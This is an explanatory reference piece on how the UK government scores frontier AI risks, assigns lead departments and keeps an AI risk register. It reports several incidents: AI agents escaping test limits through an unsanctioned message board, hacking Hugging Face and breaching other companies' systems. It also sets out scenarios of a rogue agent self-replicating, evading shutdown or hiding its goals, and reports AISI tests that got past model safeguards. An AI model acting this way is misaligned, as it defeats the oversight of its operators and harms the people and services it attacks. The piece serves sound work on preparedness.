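# How governments assess the risks of advanced AI and decide which department is responsible

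## What it means for a department to be responsible for an AI risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. Some of these systems are agents, which work on a task for hours or days and choose the steps themselves. Frontier AI poses risks in several fields at once. Criminals can use it to break into computer networks, and it can fail inside the public services that rely on it. Governments have long had procedures for scoring a risk, recording it and assigning it to a department. Those procedures don't fit AI well, because one failure can affect many departments at the same time.

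If an AI agent escaped its operator's control and disrupted public services across the United Kingdom, which minister would answer to Parliament for the government's preparations?

A reasonable person could hold any of several ministers responsible. The obvious candidate is Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for Artificial Intelligence, who told the Commons in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a written statement of 12 October, that the government is developing plans for how to respond "when AI agents cause serious harm". In a speech the same day, he described the defence of government systems as work he shares with two colleagues, as Professional Security reported in *Minister on AI, comment*. Dan Jarvis, the Security Minister at the Home Office, leads a programme across government against cyber attacks, and Baroness Lloyd of Effra is the Cyber Minister at the Department for Digital,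 Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). The secretary of state whose service had stopped working would also have to explain the failure. So might the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, as the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

The UK is the main case in what follows because its government publishes many of the documents that would settle such a question, including a list of which department leads on which type of emergency. It also has the AI Security Institute, the first body of its kind in the world, as Narayan noted in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). And it has just rearranged everything. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) led on AI policy in 2023, though the Institute for Government, in *Artificial intelligence*, listed No 10, the Treasury, the Cabinet Office and the Foreign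 Office as having an interest too. In July 2026 Burnham broke DSIT up and shared out its work, as the Cabinet Office explained in *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). These are the bodies that now matter most:

| Body | Its part in AI risk |
|---|---|
| Cabinet Office | Holds AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and the AI Security Institute; designates the lead department for each national risk |
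| AI Security Institute | Tests frontier AI models and advises ministers on their risks |
| National Cyber Security Centre | Advises on defending computer systems and receives reports of attacks |
| DCMS | Holds telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service |
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | Holds science and innovation policy |
| Home Office | Home of the Security Minister |
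| AI Taskforce | Drives the overall AI strategy under Lord Vallance and reports to the Prime Minister |
| Select committees | Groups of MPs or peers who question ministers and publish findings |

### Two kinds of AI risk

Departments create some AI risks themselves when they use systems that do harm. Discrimination is one example. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights placed it among the key risks, alongside threats to privacy and to the right to a remedy. In *AI & Human Rights* (2026), the lawyers Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor explain that a system trained on biased data reproduces the bias in its outputs, and that a person may never learn that AI influenced a decision, which makes it hard to challenge. A department would create this risk if it used such a system to sort benefit claims.

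The AI Security Institute provided another example in the summer of 2026, when an agent in one of its own tests went beyond what the operators intended. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access. It stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results, and is now tightening its limits on internet access and monitoring its tests in real time. Narayan told MPs that existing good practice would almost certainly have prevented this incident and similar ones at AI companies. That is reassuring about the technology, but it suggests that even the government's own specialist body did not fully follow good practice.

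Other risks come from frontier AI regardless of who uses it, and the most immediate is cyber attack. On 26 November 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) took its online services down as a precaution after an attack, although payments continued. Burnham told MPs that AI had enabled the attack, but he did not explain whether AI had helped human hackers or an AI agent had carried it out on its own (Martin, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, 2026). He also told them that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

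Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, also belongs here. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, described the episode in a letter to Narayan and asked what it meant for the UK's safety arrangements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The agents belonged to an American company, so no British department could have prevented the escape by managing its own tools better.

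Different people assess these risks because they have different information and powers. A team that runs a tool can examine it, find out whom it affects and switch it off, so it can assess one tool at a time, before and during use. It documents the tool in impact assessments and, in the UK, in an algorithmic transparency record, a published description written to a set standard. Assessors cannot do any of this with an attacker's model. They have to estimate what such models can do and who might misuse them, which takes specialist testing and sometimes secret intelligence. Those estimates belong in the classified National Security Risk Assessment and its published version, the National Risk Register, which cover how likely an event is and how much damage it would do.

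A single project can raise both sorts of risk, and a department that has assessed one can easily believe it has assessed both. Narayan reported that in two pilot programmes, experts used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. This work lowers the risk from outside attackers, but it also uses powerful AI on the government's own code, and somebody ought to assess that use separately.

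### The chain from official to Parliament

Inside a department, officials answer to the permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant. The UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023) states that permanent secretaries are accountable to their secretaries of state for what the department does, and that secretaries of state are accountable to Parliament for its actions and performance. If an official writes a poor risk assessment, the secretary of state will therefore usually have to defend it in public, either in the chamber or before a select committee.

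The accounting officer, a senior official who is usually the permanent secretary, has a separate duty to answer personally to Parliament for the department's spending and management. Treasury rules require the accounting officer to check that spending is lawful, proper, good value and feasible. If a minister wants to go ahead with something that fails those checks, the accounting officer asks for a written direction, which makes the minister responsible for the decision. A permanent secretary could therefore have to answer to MPs for an AI contract that wasted money, even if no minister had looked at it. The duty does not cover policy, so ministers still decide how much risk from frontier AI the country should tolerate.

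The chain works best when one secretary of state is responsible for the whole subject, and no secretary of state has that role for AI. Narayan is a minister of state, a rank below secretary of state, although he is the first AI minister to attend Cabinet (The Straits Times, *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*). Onwurah addressed her letter to him at both the Cabinet Office and the business department. When the committee that oversees the business department wrote to him about AI regulation, Narayan (2026) replied from the Cabinet Office, which is responsible for AI strategy. In September, three Cabinet ministers jointly wrote to Parliament about the July changes, in a letter that the Science and Technology Committee published as *Machinery of government changes* (2026). MPs can get ministers to reply, but it is harder for them to know in advance which minister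 is responsible for replying.

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee rejected making the AI Security Institute responsible for AI risks, although the institute knows most about the models. The committee noted that the institute is not a regulator, and that decisions about which risks society should accept must rest with the government, which is accountable to Parliament. A minister therefore has to decide what to do when the institute warns that a model is dangerous.

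### Responsible, accountable and risk owner

Here, the people responsible for a task are those who do it. The person accountable for it must explain the result to someone entitled to demand an explanation. A risk owner is the person or body that must ensure that a risk continues to be assessed and managed, whoever does the individual tasks.

The attack on DWP shows how different people can hold the three roles. The technical staff who run the online services are responsible for securing them. The risk owner would normally be a senior official, whose job was to know months before the attack how likely it was and whether the defences were keeping up. The accountable person is the Work and Pensions Secretary, named as Pat McFadden in ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026). After the attack, Burnham ordered an urgent investigation into the cause. He also asked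 DWP to take forward an expert-led review of the lessons for the rest of government, and asked the Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service, to commission a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. These orders gave more people work to do, but McFadden still had to answer for his department.

AI makes the risk owner's position harder. An official at DWP cannot measure what an attacker's AI can do, and must rely on the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre to estimate it. If the estimate arrives late, the official will get the assessment wrong through no obvious fault of their own, and it is not clear who should then be held accountable for the error.

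A lead government department is the one named to lead on a given national risk, from identifying it to recovering from it. The UK Government says this department "does not take sole responsibility". It has to find the other departments involved, settle who does what and coordinate them.

### Five tests of a clear assignment

The UK Government gives lead departments six duties: to anticipate risks, assess them, prevent or reduce them, prepare, respond and recover. It also says that clear ownership is essential. The five tests below are this reference's own, and no government publishes them as a set. Each lets an outsider check one or more of those duties or the chain of accountability to Parliament.

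1. There is a named owner. One department, or better still one post, holds the risk at each stage. The government's list of lead departments has 46 entries, and none names AI. A reader could try to place an escaped agent by its effects: the list gives disruption of financial services to the Treasury, for instance. For disruption of government services not covered elsewhere, it provides only for the Cabinet Office to "support a response", which leaves open who should have assessed the risk beforehand. The usual sign of failure is an announcement that several bodies are working together, with no indication of who leads.

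2. The owner has powers and money that match the task. Money is the easier half to find. The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million a year, and in September Narayan listed £115 million for two new programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build a capability to respond to incidents involving agents. Powers are scarcer. The institute depends on AI companies' voluntary cooperation, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counted the lack of statutory access to models, and of any power to halt their deployment, among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found no new regulatory power and no timetable in the measures of 12 October, as ITPro reported in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Even the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets cyber rules for services such as health and energy,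 leaves government services for a later review.

3. There is a dated assessment, made by a stated method. Lead departments must already judge the likelihood and impact of a risk, including its reasonable worst-case scenario: the worst plausible form, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. With AI the date matters unusually. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute published tests of how long a cyber task frontier models can handle dependably. From late 2024 onwards that length had been doubling every five months, as Narayan told MPs. At that pace it grows about fivefold in a year, so an assessment can go badly out of date between annual reviews. Dates also expose stale assignments. The list of lead departments dates from August 2023 and still gives telecoms to DSIT, which no longer exists.

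4. There is a plan, with a route for escalation. Somebody has written down who acts first, whom they call when the problem outgrows them, and who decides if two departments both claim the lead or both decline it. The UK has a general rule for disputed cases: the Cabinet Office advises the Prime Minister on the most suitable department and coordinates the response in the meantime. That may be too slow for an AI agent. The Cabinet Office itself warned, in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), that a major incident of this sort could play out quicker and wider than those governments are designed to handle. In October the specific plans were still in development.

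5. There is a public record on which someone can be questioned. A written ministerial statement meets this test well, because it carries a date and a name, and MPs can hold the minister to it later. A press release that promises to "explore" a measure gives them much less to work with. Some secrecy is legitimate, and the government left a small number of risk types off its list of lead departments on national security grounds. But a government can usually keep the details of a scenario secret and still publish the name of the department that has to prepare for it.

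## Scoring advanced AI in a national risk assessment

The UK government uses the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) to decide which dangers are serious enough for departments to plan for. The latest public version, the *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026. The method works best for dangers like flooding, where assessors have decades of records and can roughly predict what will happen. For frontier AI, they have very few records and little basis for predicting how the systems will behave.

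### How the UK scores a risk

Officials first draw up a list of risks by consulting scientists, emergency planners and other experts inside and outside government, as the Cabinet Office explained in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a report on the plan's first year. Each risk goes to a lead government department, which is responsible for the entry and scores it.

The department then writes a reasonable worst-case scenario. For river flooding, this is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The choice of scenario matters a great deal because the department scores the scenario, not the general topic. The new entry on cyber attacks against water infrastructure covers an attacker who gets into a water company's control systems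 and plants destructive malware, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. An attack on several companies at once might well get a different score.

The department gives the scenario one score for likelihood and another for impact:

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
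| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic |

Likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens within a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two for malicious risks, because those can change much more quickly. Impact covers seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. The overall score depends mainly on the most severe consequences.

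A pandemic from an unknown pathogen and the attack on the water company both score 4 for likelihood, but the pandemic scores 5 for impact and the attack only 3. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an impact score of 3 means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

Finally, panels of technical and scientific experts review the work, each under an independent chair. To help catch groupthink, the panels include members from industry, charities, universities and local bodies as well as government. The department is still responsible for producing the numbers and updates them on a rolling basis, so the classified assessment can be more recent than the published register.

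### What the time period does to a score

If an event has the same chance *p* of happening every year, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For illustration, a yearly chance of 2% gives a 4.0% chance over two years (1 − 0.98²) and a 9.6% chance over five (1 − 0.98⁵). If the chance changes from year to year, the assessor multiplies the chances that the event does not happen in each year and subtracts the result from 1.

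| Yearly chance | Over two years | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, steady | 4.0% (score 3) | 9.6% (score 4) |
| 0.5%, steady | Just under 1% (score 2) | 2.5% (score 3) |
| 0.5%, doubling each year | 1.5% (score 3) | 14.7% (score 4) |

In the first row, the same danger can score 3 or 4 depending on whether the department classifies it as malicious. That choice is difficult for an AI agent that escapes its operator. The five-year period seems to apply because nobody intended the harm, but malicious risks are assessed over two years because they change quickly, and AI also changes quickly.

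The other two rows start from the same yearly chance but end far apart because the assessor assumed a different trend in each. The chance of a flood usually changes too slowly to matter much over five years, but with AI the trend may be the most important number in the calculation, and the published scale has no place to record it. A score can also go out of date quickly. If the doubling continued and the department repeated the five-year calculation two years later, it would get about 51%, which scores 5. A real risk could not keep doubling for long, but a few years of doubling would be enough to make the score out of date.

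### Where AI sits

AI first appeared in the register in 2023, in a passage that described its implications as "spanning chronic and acute" (Tech Monitor, *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed*, 2023), but it did not get its own entry. The government removed chronic risks, including AI and climate change, from that edition (Owen, *Climate change dropped from government risk register*, 2023). The Cabinet Office said this made the register more usable for people who deal with emergencies, and that chronic risks needed a separate process. Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that the document "barely mentioned" AI. In July 2026, he presented the new edition to Parliament as Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister.

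The separate process led to the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025, which covers 26 long-term risks. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, wrote it together. They decided that probabilities work less well for systemic and enduring risks, so they instead gathered evidence and had outside experts challenge it, then ran workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks affect one another. The entries therefore have no scores for likelihood or impact.

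The four-page AI entry concentrates on frontier AI. It covers biased outputs, data poisoning (where somebody plants harmful examples in a model's training data), disinformation, fraud, child sexual abuse material, cyber attacks and the loss of jobs and tax revenue. The entry forecasts that easier access to AI will help less skilled attackers in the short term, and raises the possibility of an arms race between countries over a longer period. A diagram links AI to seven other risks, two of them acute: cyber attack, and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

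The entry does not mention loss of control; the closest it comes is a remark that rapid advances may outpace safety measures. It also does not name an owner for the risk. It lists the AI Security Institute, an NHS laboratory and a research programme on AI security as "example mitigations", with a warning that such examples may not represent current policy. In April 2026 four MPs (Berry, Collins and colleagues, 2026) asked the government to give Parliament and the public its analysis for managing the chronic technology risks, including AI, which suggests they did not think the published entry was enough.

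The entry is also ageing. Its figure for how fast the computing power used in training grows, doubling every three to four months, comes from a 2023 government review. Ministers plan a new edition before the end of this Parliament. The government has a separate AI risk register, which the former science department began.

The 2026 National Risk Register, which has 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, treats AI mainly as something that makes other risks worse. The government added seven risks, including cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water and police systems, and cited the rapid spread of AI as part of the background, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*. None of the risks that the government's guide highlights as new or most significant is about AI itself. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha,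 Collins and colleagues, 2026), which critiques the national method, describes both the register and the NSRA as treating AI as a chronic driver and not as an acute risk.

The guide connects the two documents by requiring risk owners to provide evidence, at every update, of how chronic risks show up in acute events, interact with them and make them worse. The owner of the water entry, for instance, would have to explain how AI changes the attack. AI can automate parts of an attack and lower the skill required, which could raise the likelihood score. It might also let the attacker do more damage before anyone notices, which could raise the impact score.

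This duty is sensible and draws AI to the attention of people who might otherwise ignore it, but each owner considers AI only in relation to a single risk entry. The department that owns the water risk has no particular reason to ask how the same AI system might be affecting hospitals. When an MP asked about simultaneous emergencies, Jarvis (2026), in *National Security*, replied that policy makers are "encouraged" to identify linked and compound risks at each update, which is much weaker than requiring them to do so.

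### Trying the method on loss of control

A department writing the missing scenario might, for example, describe an AI agent, built by a foreign company, that copies itself onto rented computers, breaks into several firms that supply public services, and keeps running for a week after its developer tries to shut it down.

A department scoring the impact of advanced AI could borrow much of the analysis behind the register's existing entry for "digital resilience failure". That entry is based on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024 and describes communications, emergency services, transport, border control and financial systems that stop working. Deciding how severe a scenario to score is harder, because a reasonable worst case leaves out highly unlikely extremes and experts disagree about which outcomes are extreme. The scale also ends at "catastrophic", so it cannot distinguish a month of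 severe disruption from a permanent loss of human control.

Likelihood is much harder to score. Several incidents in 2026 showed that AI agents can break into outside systems without being told to. OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, and ITPro reported that four versions of Anthropic's Claude breached other companies' systems. These incidents prove that small failures happen, but because none grew into a national emergency, they are little help in estimating how often one would.

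An assessor with no useful record has to rely on expert judgement, and Mengesha and colleagues note that experts' timelines for AI differ by orders of magnitude. If their estimates for this scenario differed by a factor of 100, one expert might say 0.1%, which scores 1, and another 10%, which scores 4. Averaging the two would hide the fact that nobody knows how likely the scenario is.

Mengesha and colleagues also argue that the NSRA excludes this type of risk by design, because it leaves out anything more than two years away or less likely than once in 100,000 years. Their claim about the two-year limit is too strong, because the government's guide gives five years for non-malicious risks. The likelihood threshold may not matter much, because they cite forecasts well above it.

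A more serious problem is that one AI failure could cause several of the emergencies in the assessment at once. Suppose three entries each have a 4% chance of happening over the same period. If they are independent, the chance that all three happen is 0.04³, or about 1 in 16,000. But if 1 percentage point of each 4% comes from a single AI failure that would cause all three, that chance is at least 1 in 100. The government would then need a very different plan, but the grid would look the same because each entry would still have a 4% chance and score 3.

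### Should AI be a chronic risk, an acute risk or both?

The government has reasonable grounds for calling AI a chronic risk. Much of the harm it expects, such as lost jobs, biased decisions and weaker trust in what people read, builds up over years without causing a sudden emergency. Most of the sudden harms already have entries in the register. A hospital without computers needs the same help whether an AI agent, a criminal or a faulty update caused the failure, and the government plans for these common consequences regardless of cause. A separate AI entry could count the same damage twice, and it would need a likelihood score that nobody could defend. When an MP asked in February 2026 whether the next register would include loss of control, Jarvis pointed to AI's status as a chronic risk.

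The government defines an acute risk as a discrete, time-bound event that requires a sudden emergency response. An AI agent that escapes and disrupts public services fits that definition, which supports adding an acute scenario to the main list of emergencies. Ministers seem to treat this as an acute risk in practice, since the government is already preparing for serious incidents involving autonomous AI, as the news agency WAM reported in October. It is odd to leave such incidents off the list while preparing for them.

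Planning for consequences that many risks share helps hospitals cope without computers, but it does not prepare officials to stop an AI agent that is copying itself to new machines. Officials would need to know which company to call, which cloud providers to approach and what they could legally order those companies to do. If the assessment included a worst-case scenario of this kind, a department would have to work out the answers, and an expert panel would then check them.

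The government can treat AI as both a chronic and an acute risk. Infectious disease already appears in both documents, with antimicrobial resistance as a chronic risk and a pandemic as an acute one. Cyber security has a chronic entry on how the threat is changing and several acute entries on particular attacks. The pandemic entry also covers "disease X", a pathogen that nobody has identified, which answers the claim that the method requires a known cause. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because past pandemics give some idea of how often new pathogens spread, whereas there is no past AI catastrophe to learn from.

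On balance, the argument for including both a chronic entry and a scored scenario is stronger. The likelihood score would be unreliable, but it would still be more useful than a chronic entry that never mentions the event. The department should publish the score as a range, with a date and a note on how far the experts disagreed.

### What critics said before, and what changed

Some of these problems are older than the current worry about AI. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), the House of Lords committee on risk assessment and risk planning criticised the government for looking only two years ahead, handling unlikely but very damaging events badly and keeping too much secret. The same year, the Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the NSRA method at the government's request. It recommended using several scenarios for a risk instead of one, and paying more attention to how risks affect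 each other and whether the country was ready for them.

An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, as Mengesha and colleagues recall, but planners had not anticipated a disease that people could spread without symptoms. They expected a pandemic but prepared for one unlike Covid-19. Planning based on an AI scenario could easily fail in the same way. A government might plan in detail for an agent that escapes from a company's laboratory and then face one that criminals had downloaded and modified.

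The government then extended the assessment period for non-malicious risks from two years to five. It based the 2023 register directly on the classified assessment (Cabinet Office, *Risk assessment methodology*, 2023) and gave chronic risks their own analysis. It also brought in more outside experts, and it now plans for all five routes of pandemic transmission.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued after the 2023 edition that this was not enough. It said the government should assess vulnerability to acute risks as well as their likelihood, by looking at existing protections, response plans and how fast an emergency would develop. For AI, speed may be the most useful of these, because assessors can estimate how long officials would have to react even when they cannot say how likely the event is.

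### Five futures without probabilities

The Government Office for Science tried a different approach in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June. The report, which it developed with the AI Security Institute and the science department, sets out five possible futures and deliberately gives no likelihoods. Each future assumes that the UK government does nothing new, so that officials can use it to test a policy.

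The office began with six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many jobs it displaces and how far countries cooperate. It scored each future on a five-point scale for each uncertainty. The original 2023 version had five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. Analysts removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted on the final five. The office kept that basic approach for 2026 but rewrote the futures. In the table, a high security score means AI stays under control and does less harm.

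| Future | Capability | Security | Control over AI in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | Agents sometimes surprise their operators, with limited damage |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | Operators occasionally lose control; rogue systems cause outages and evade shutdown |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | Systems generally behave as intended, but standards are hard to enforce worldwide |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | Systems generally behave as intended, but people overrule them less and less |
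| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | The leading system hides its goals and controls critical systems |

Loss of control appears in the Open Frontier scenario as well as in Take-Off, which is probably the most useful result for risk assessors. Open Frontier has the lowest capability score, so the government's scientists think a rogue system could disrupt services even if progress slows. This undermines any plan to wait for much more powerful models before preparing.

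The futures help officials find weak points in a policy. An official can ask whether a cyber defence plan still works in Open Frontier, where attackers generally stay ahead of defenders. The futures are less helpful for dividing spending between AI and floods, because they don't put the two risks on a common scale. They also go out of date. As one sign of progress, the office noted that in February 2026 models could complete software tasks of about 12 hours half the time. METR, the research group behind that measure, reported up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026).

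### Planning by what a response needs

Mengesha and colleagues propose setting likelihood aside and asking what the government would need to be able to do. They use "capability" to mean something the state can do, such as stopping the deployment of a model, not the model's abilities. Armed forces and emergency agencies have planned this way for years.

One method uses scenarios chosen for variety. It starts with four types of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attack and AI-assisted cyber attack. Each type has three yes-or-no questions, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and the aim is to find a scenario for each of the eight possible combinations of answers. This makes it harder to keep imagining the same disaster. In the United States, 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios once concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities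 towards terrorist attacks.

Next they rate each capability against each scenario. They ask whether it applies, whether the government could use it in time and whether anything else could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. A government can apply different rules to the results. Under a "no-regret" rule, it counts the scenarios in which a capability applies, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and causes no more than moderate side effects. Under a worst-case rule, it considers only the most severe scenarios and only capabilities that have no substitute.

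The team tried this on 13 of 65 capabilities. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop the crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing the deployment of AI systems qualified in 32%. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, so lacking even one could ruin the response. Existing institutions looked better prepared for biological and cyber attacks.

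These are early results from a small group that mostly rated its own list, with at most two ratings for each capability, and the authors say the ranking is tentative. More seriously, if every scenario counts equally, the ranking depends on which scenarios the team included, so the team still has to judge what is likely or important when it chooses them. However, the method produces a list of things to build, which a minister can act on more easily than a likelihood score of 3.

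The UK already does something similar for other emergencies. In 2026 the government assessed 23 response capabilities and, for the first time, had a dedicated team try to find faults in the assessment. It tested the capabilities against planning assumptions based on reasonable worst-case scenarios. So if the register has no acute scenario for loss of control, nobody has to test whether the government could contain a runaway agent, even if the tests for power cuts and cyber attacks go well.

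### What the current review may change

The Cabinet Office is reviewing the NSRA method and will apply the lessons from 2027. It aims to build its guidance on vulnerable people into the method, make sure the analysis is robust and consider multiple scenarios for a risk.

AI is the risk for which multiple scenarios would help most. A department could describe an AI agent's escape that the developer stops within hours, a longer escape that disrupts several services, and an attack in which criminals deliberately release an agent. It could then score each scenario separately and see which preparations help in all three. The range of scores would also show ministers how uncertain the assessment is.

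The Cabinet Office's description of the review does not mention AI, the two-year and five-year periods or the boundary between acute and chronic risks. Adding scenarios to each entry will not help with loss of control, which has no entry. The government could add one under the present method or the new one, but a department would first have to agree to own the risk.

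## Keeping a central register of AI risks

A risk register is a working list of things that could go wrong, with an owner for each. The UK's AI risk register could hold risks that have no entry in the national assessment, such as an AI agent that escapes its operator. Officials could record that risk straight away, write "unknown" beside the likelihood, name an owner and attach any evidence. They could do the same for slow harms such as lost jobs. If the evidence improved, they could turn the entry into a scored scenario.

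A central register also brings together risks that departments would otherwise assess alone. A team that holds all the AI entries can see when several of them depend on the same assumption. For instance, many entries might depend on the assumption that freely downloadable models trail the best commercial ones by four to eight months, the range in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. That gap matters because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. If the gap closed, the team could ask the owners of all the affected entries to reassess them in the same week.

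### What happened to the UK's register

In February 2024 the government said it had set up a central function for AI regulation and was recruiting a team to assess and monitor AI risks across sectors. In DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), ministers also promised to consult regulators, academics, civil society and industry on a "cross-economy AI risk register". The document defines AI risks broadly, as any harmful outcomes that might arise from developing or using AI, and the government planned work on issues ranging from discrimination and election interference to biosecurity.

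The register belonged to DSIT's Central AI Risk Function, the team that ran the processes for identifying, assessing and preparing for AI risks. When an MP asked how many risks were on the register, DSIT gave no number but said that publication would begin from spring 2024. It also said that reducing the risks was a job for the whole of government, and that it worked with the departments, agencies and regulators that owned each risk.

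A published version is hard to find and may never have existed. A general election changed the government in July 2024, which might explain why the promise lapsed. In January 2026 an MP asked DSIT what assessment it had made of the risks of AI. Narayan, then a junior minister there, pointed to the AI Security Institute and its trends report but did not mention the register, which his department had owned. Officials may still have been using it privately, but if it had been central to the government's thinking, his answer would have been an obvious place to mention it.

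It is also unclear who has held the register since July 2026, when the government dissolved DSIT. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet on the changes does not mention the register or the Central AI Risk Function. No public statement seems to name a new holder.

The Cabinet Office now holds AI strategy, so it is the department most likely to keep the register. Within it, the most likely team is the AI Taskforce, which Ollie Ilott leads as a director general, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). But part of the taskforce's job is to promote growth through AI, and officials with that job should not be the only ones who decide whether an AI risk has become more serious. The officials who run the national risk assessment would have less of a conflict of interest, though they probably know less about AI.

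Somebody should at least check the register's old entries. On 30 November, the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT, which has been dissolved. If the register has not been updated either, it may still list DSIT as the owner of some risks.

### What an entry needs

An official new to the job should be able to read an entry and know what to do next. The example below is fictional, including its numbers and dates, but the November attack on DWP shows the scenario is realistic. The scores use the five-point scales from the national assessment.

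| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Within two years, criminals use a frontier model to break into DWP's network. Online benefit services stop for three weeks and some payments arrive late. |
| Owner | The director general in charge of DWP's digital services |
| Level before mitigation | Likelihood 5 (about 45%), impact 3 |
| Level after mitigation | Likelihood 4 (about 14%), impact 2, once both actions below are complete |
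| Evidence | The AI Security Institute's latest cyber tests; the National Cyber Security Centre's count of AI-assisted attacks; the investigation into the November attack |
| Warning indicators and thresholds | A downloadable model solves the institute's hardest test network. Reports of AI-assisted attacks double within a month. More than 5% of DWP's internet-facing systems wait over 48 hours for an urgent security fix. |
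| Actions | Disconnect old systems that staff cannot fix, by 31 January 2027. Rehearse paying benefits from backups, by 31 March 2027. Each action has a manager and a budget. |
| Last review | 4 December 2026. Next review by 4 March 2027, or within five working days of an indicator crossing its threshold. |

The register assigns each risk to a post, so the risk still has an owner when the person in that post moves on. It also sets thresholds in advance, because it is much easier to agree on what would be alarming then than afterwards, when a higher score would cost somebody money.

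The two likelihoods come from the formula for a risk that repeats over several years, with serious attempts by criminals in place of years. If 30 independent attempts each have a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 45%. If better defences cut each attempt's chance to 0.5%, the overall chance falls to about 14%. The difference between the two likelihoods reflects how much the department thinks its defences reduce the risk, and a sceptical reader should question that estimate first. If the defences cut each attempt's chance only to 1%, the overall chance would be about 26% and the likelihood would still score 5.

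The lower level also applies only once the work is finished. If a department reports the lower level in December, while the old systems are still online, it is taking credit for work it has not finished.

### Getting evidence to the register

The AI Security Institute is the main source of evidence about what AI models can do. It tests whether they can find weaknesses in software, help with dangerous biology and chemistry, do AI research and copy themselves to other machines. It also tries to get past companies' safeguards and studies how AI affects the people who use it. Some tests are sets of questions that a computer marks. In others, an AI agent must move through a simulated network, or researchers compare how people do on a task with and without AI.

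In December 2025 the institute published its first trends report, which drew on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. No later edition seems to have followed, although DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described it as becoming a regular publication. These were some of the main results:

| Test | Earlier success rate | Success rate in 2025 |
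|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks for someone with under a year's experience | Just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Tests of self-replication | 5% (2023) | 60% |

The institute had seen no model try to replicate itself without being told to. In biology, people with no expertise used AI to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Their odds of producing a workable set (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 4.7 times those of people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have. The institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, but getting past one model's safeguards took about 40 times as much expert effort as getting past those of another model released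 six months earlier.

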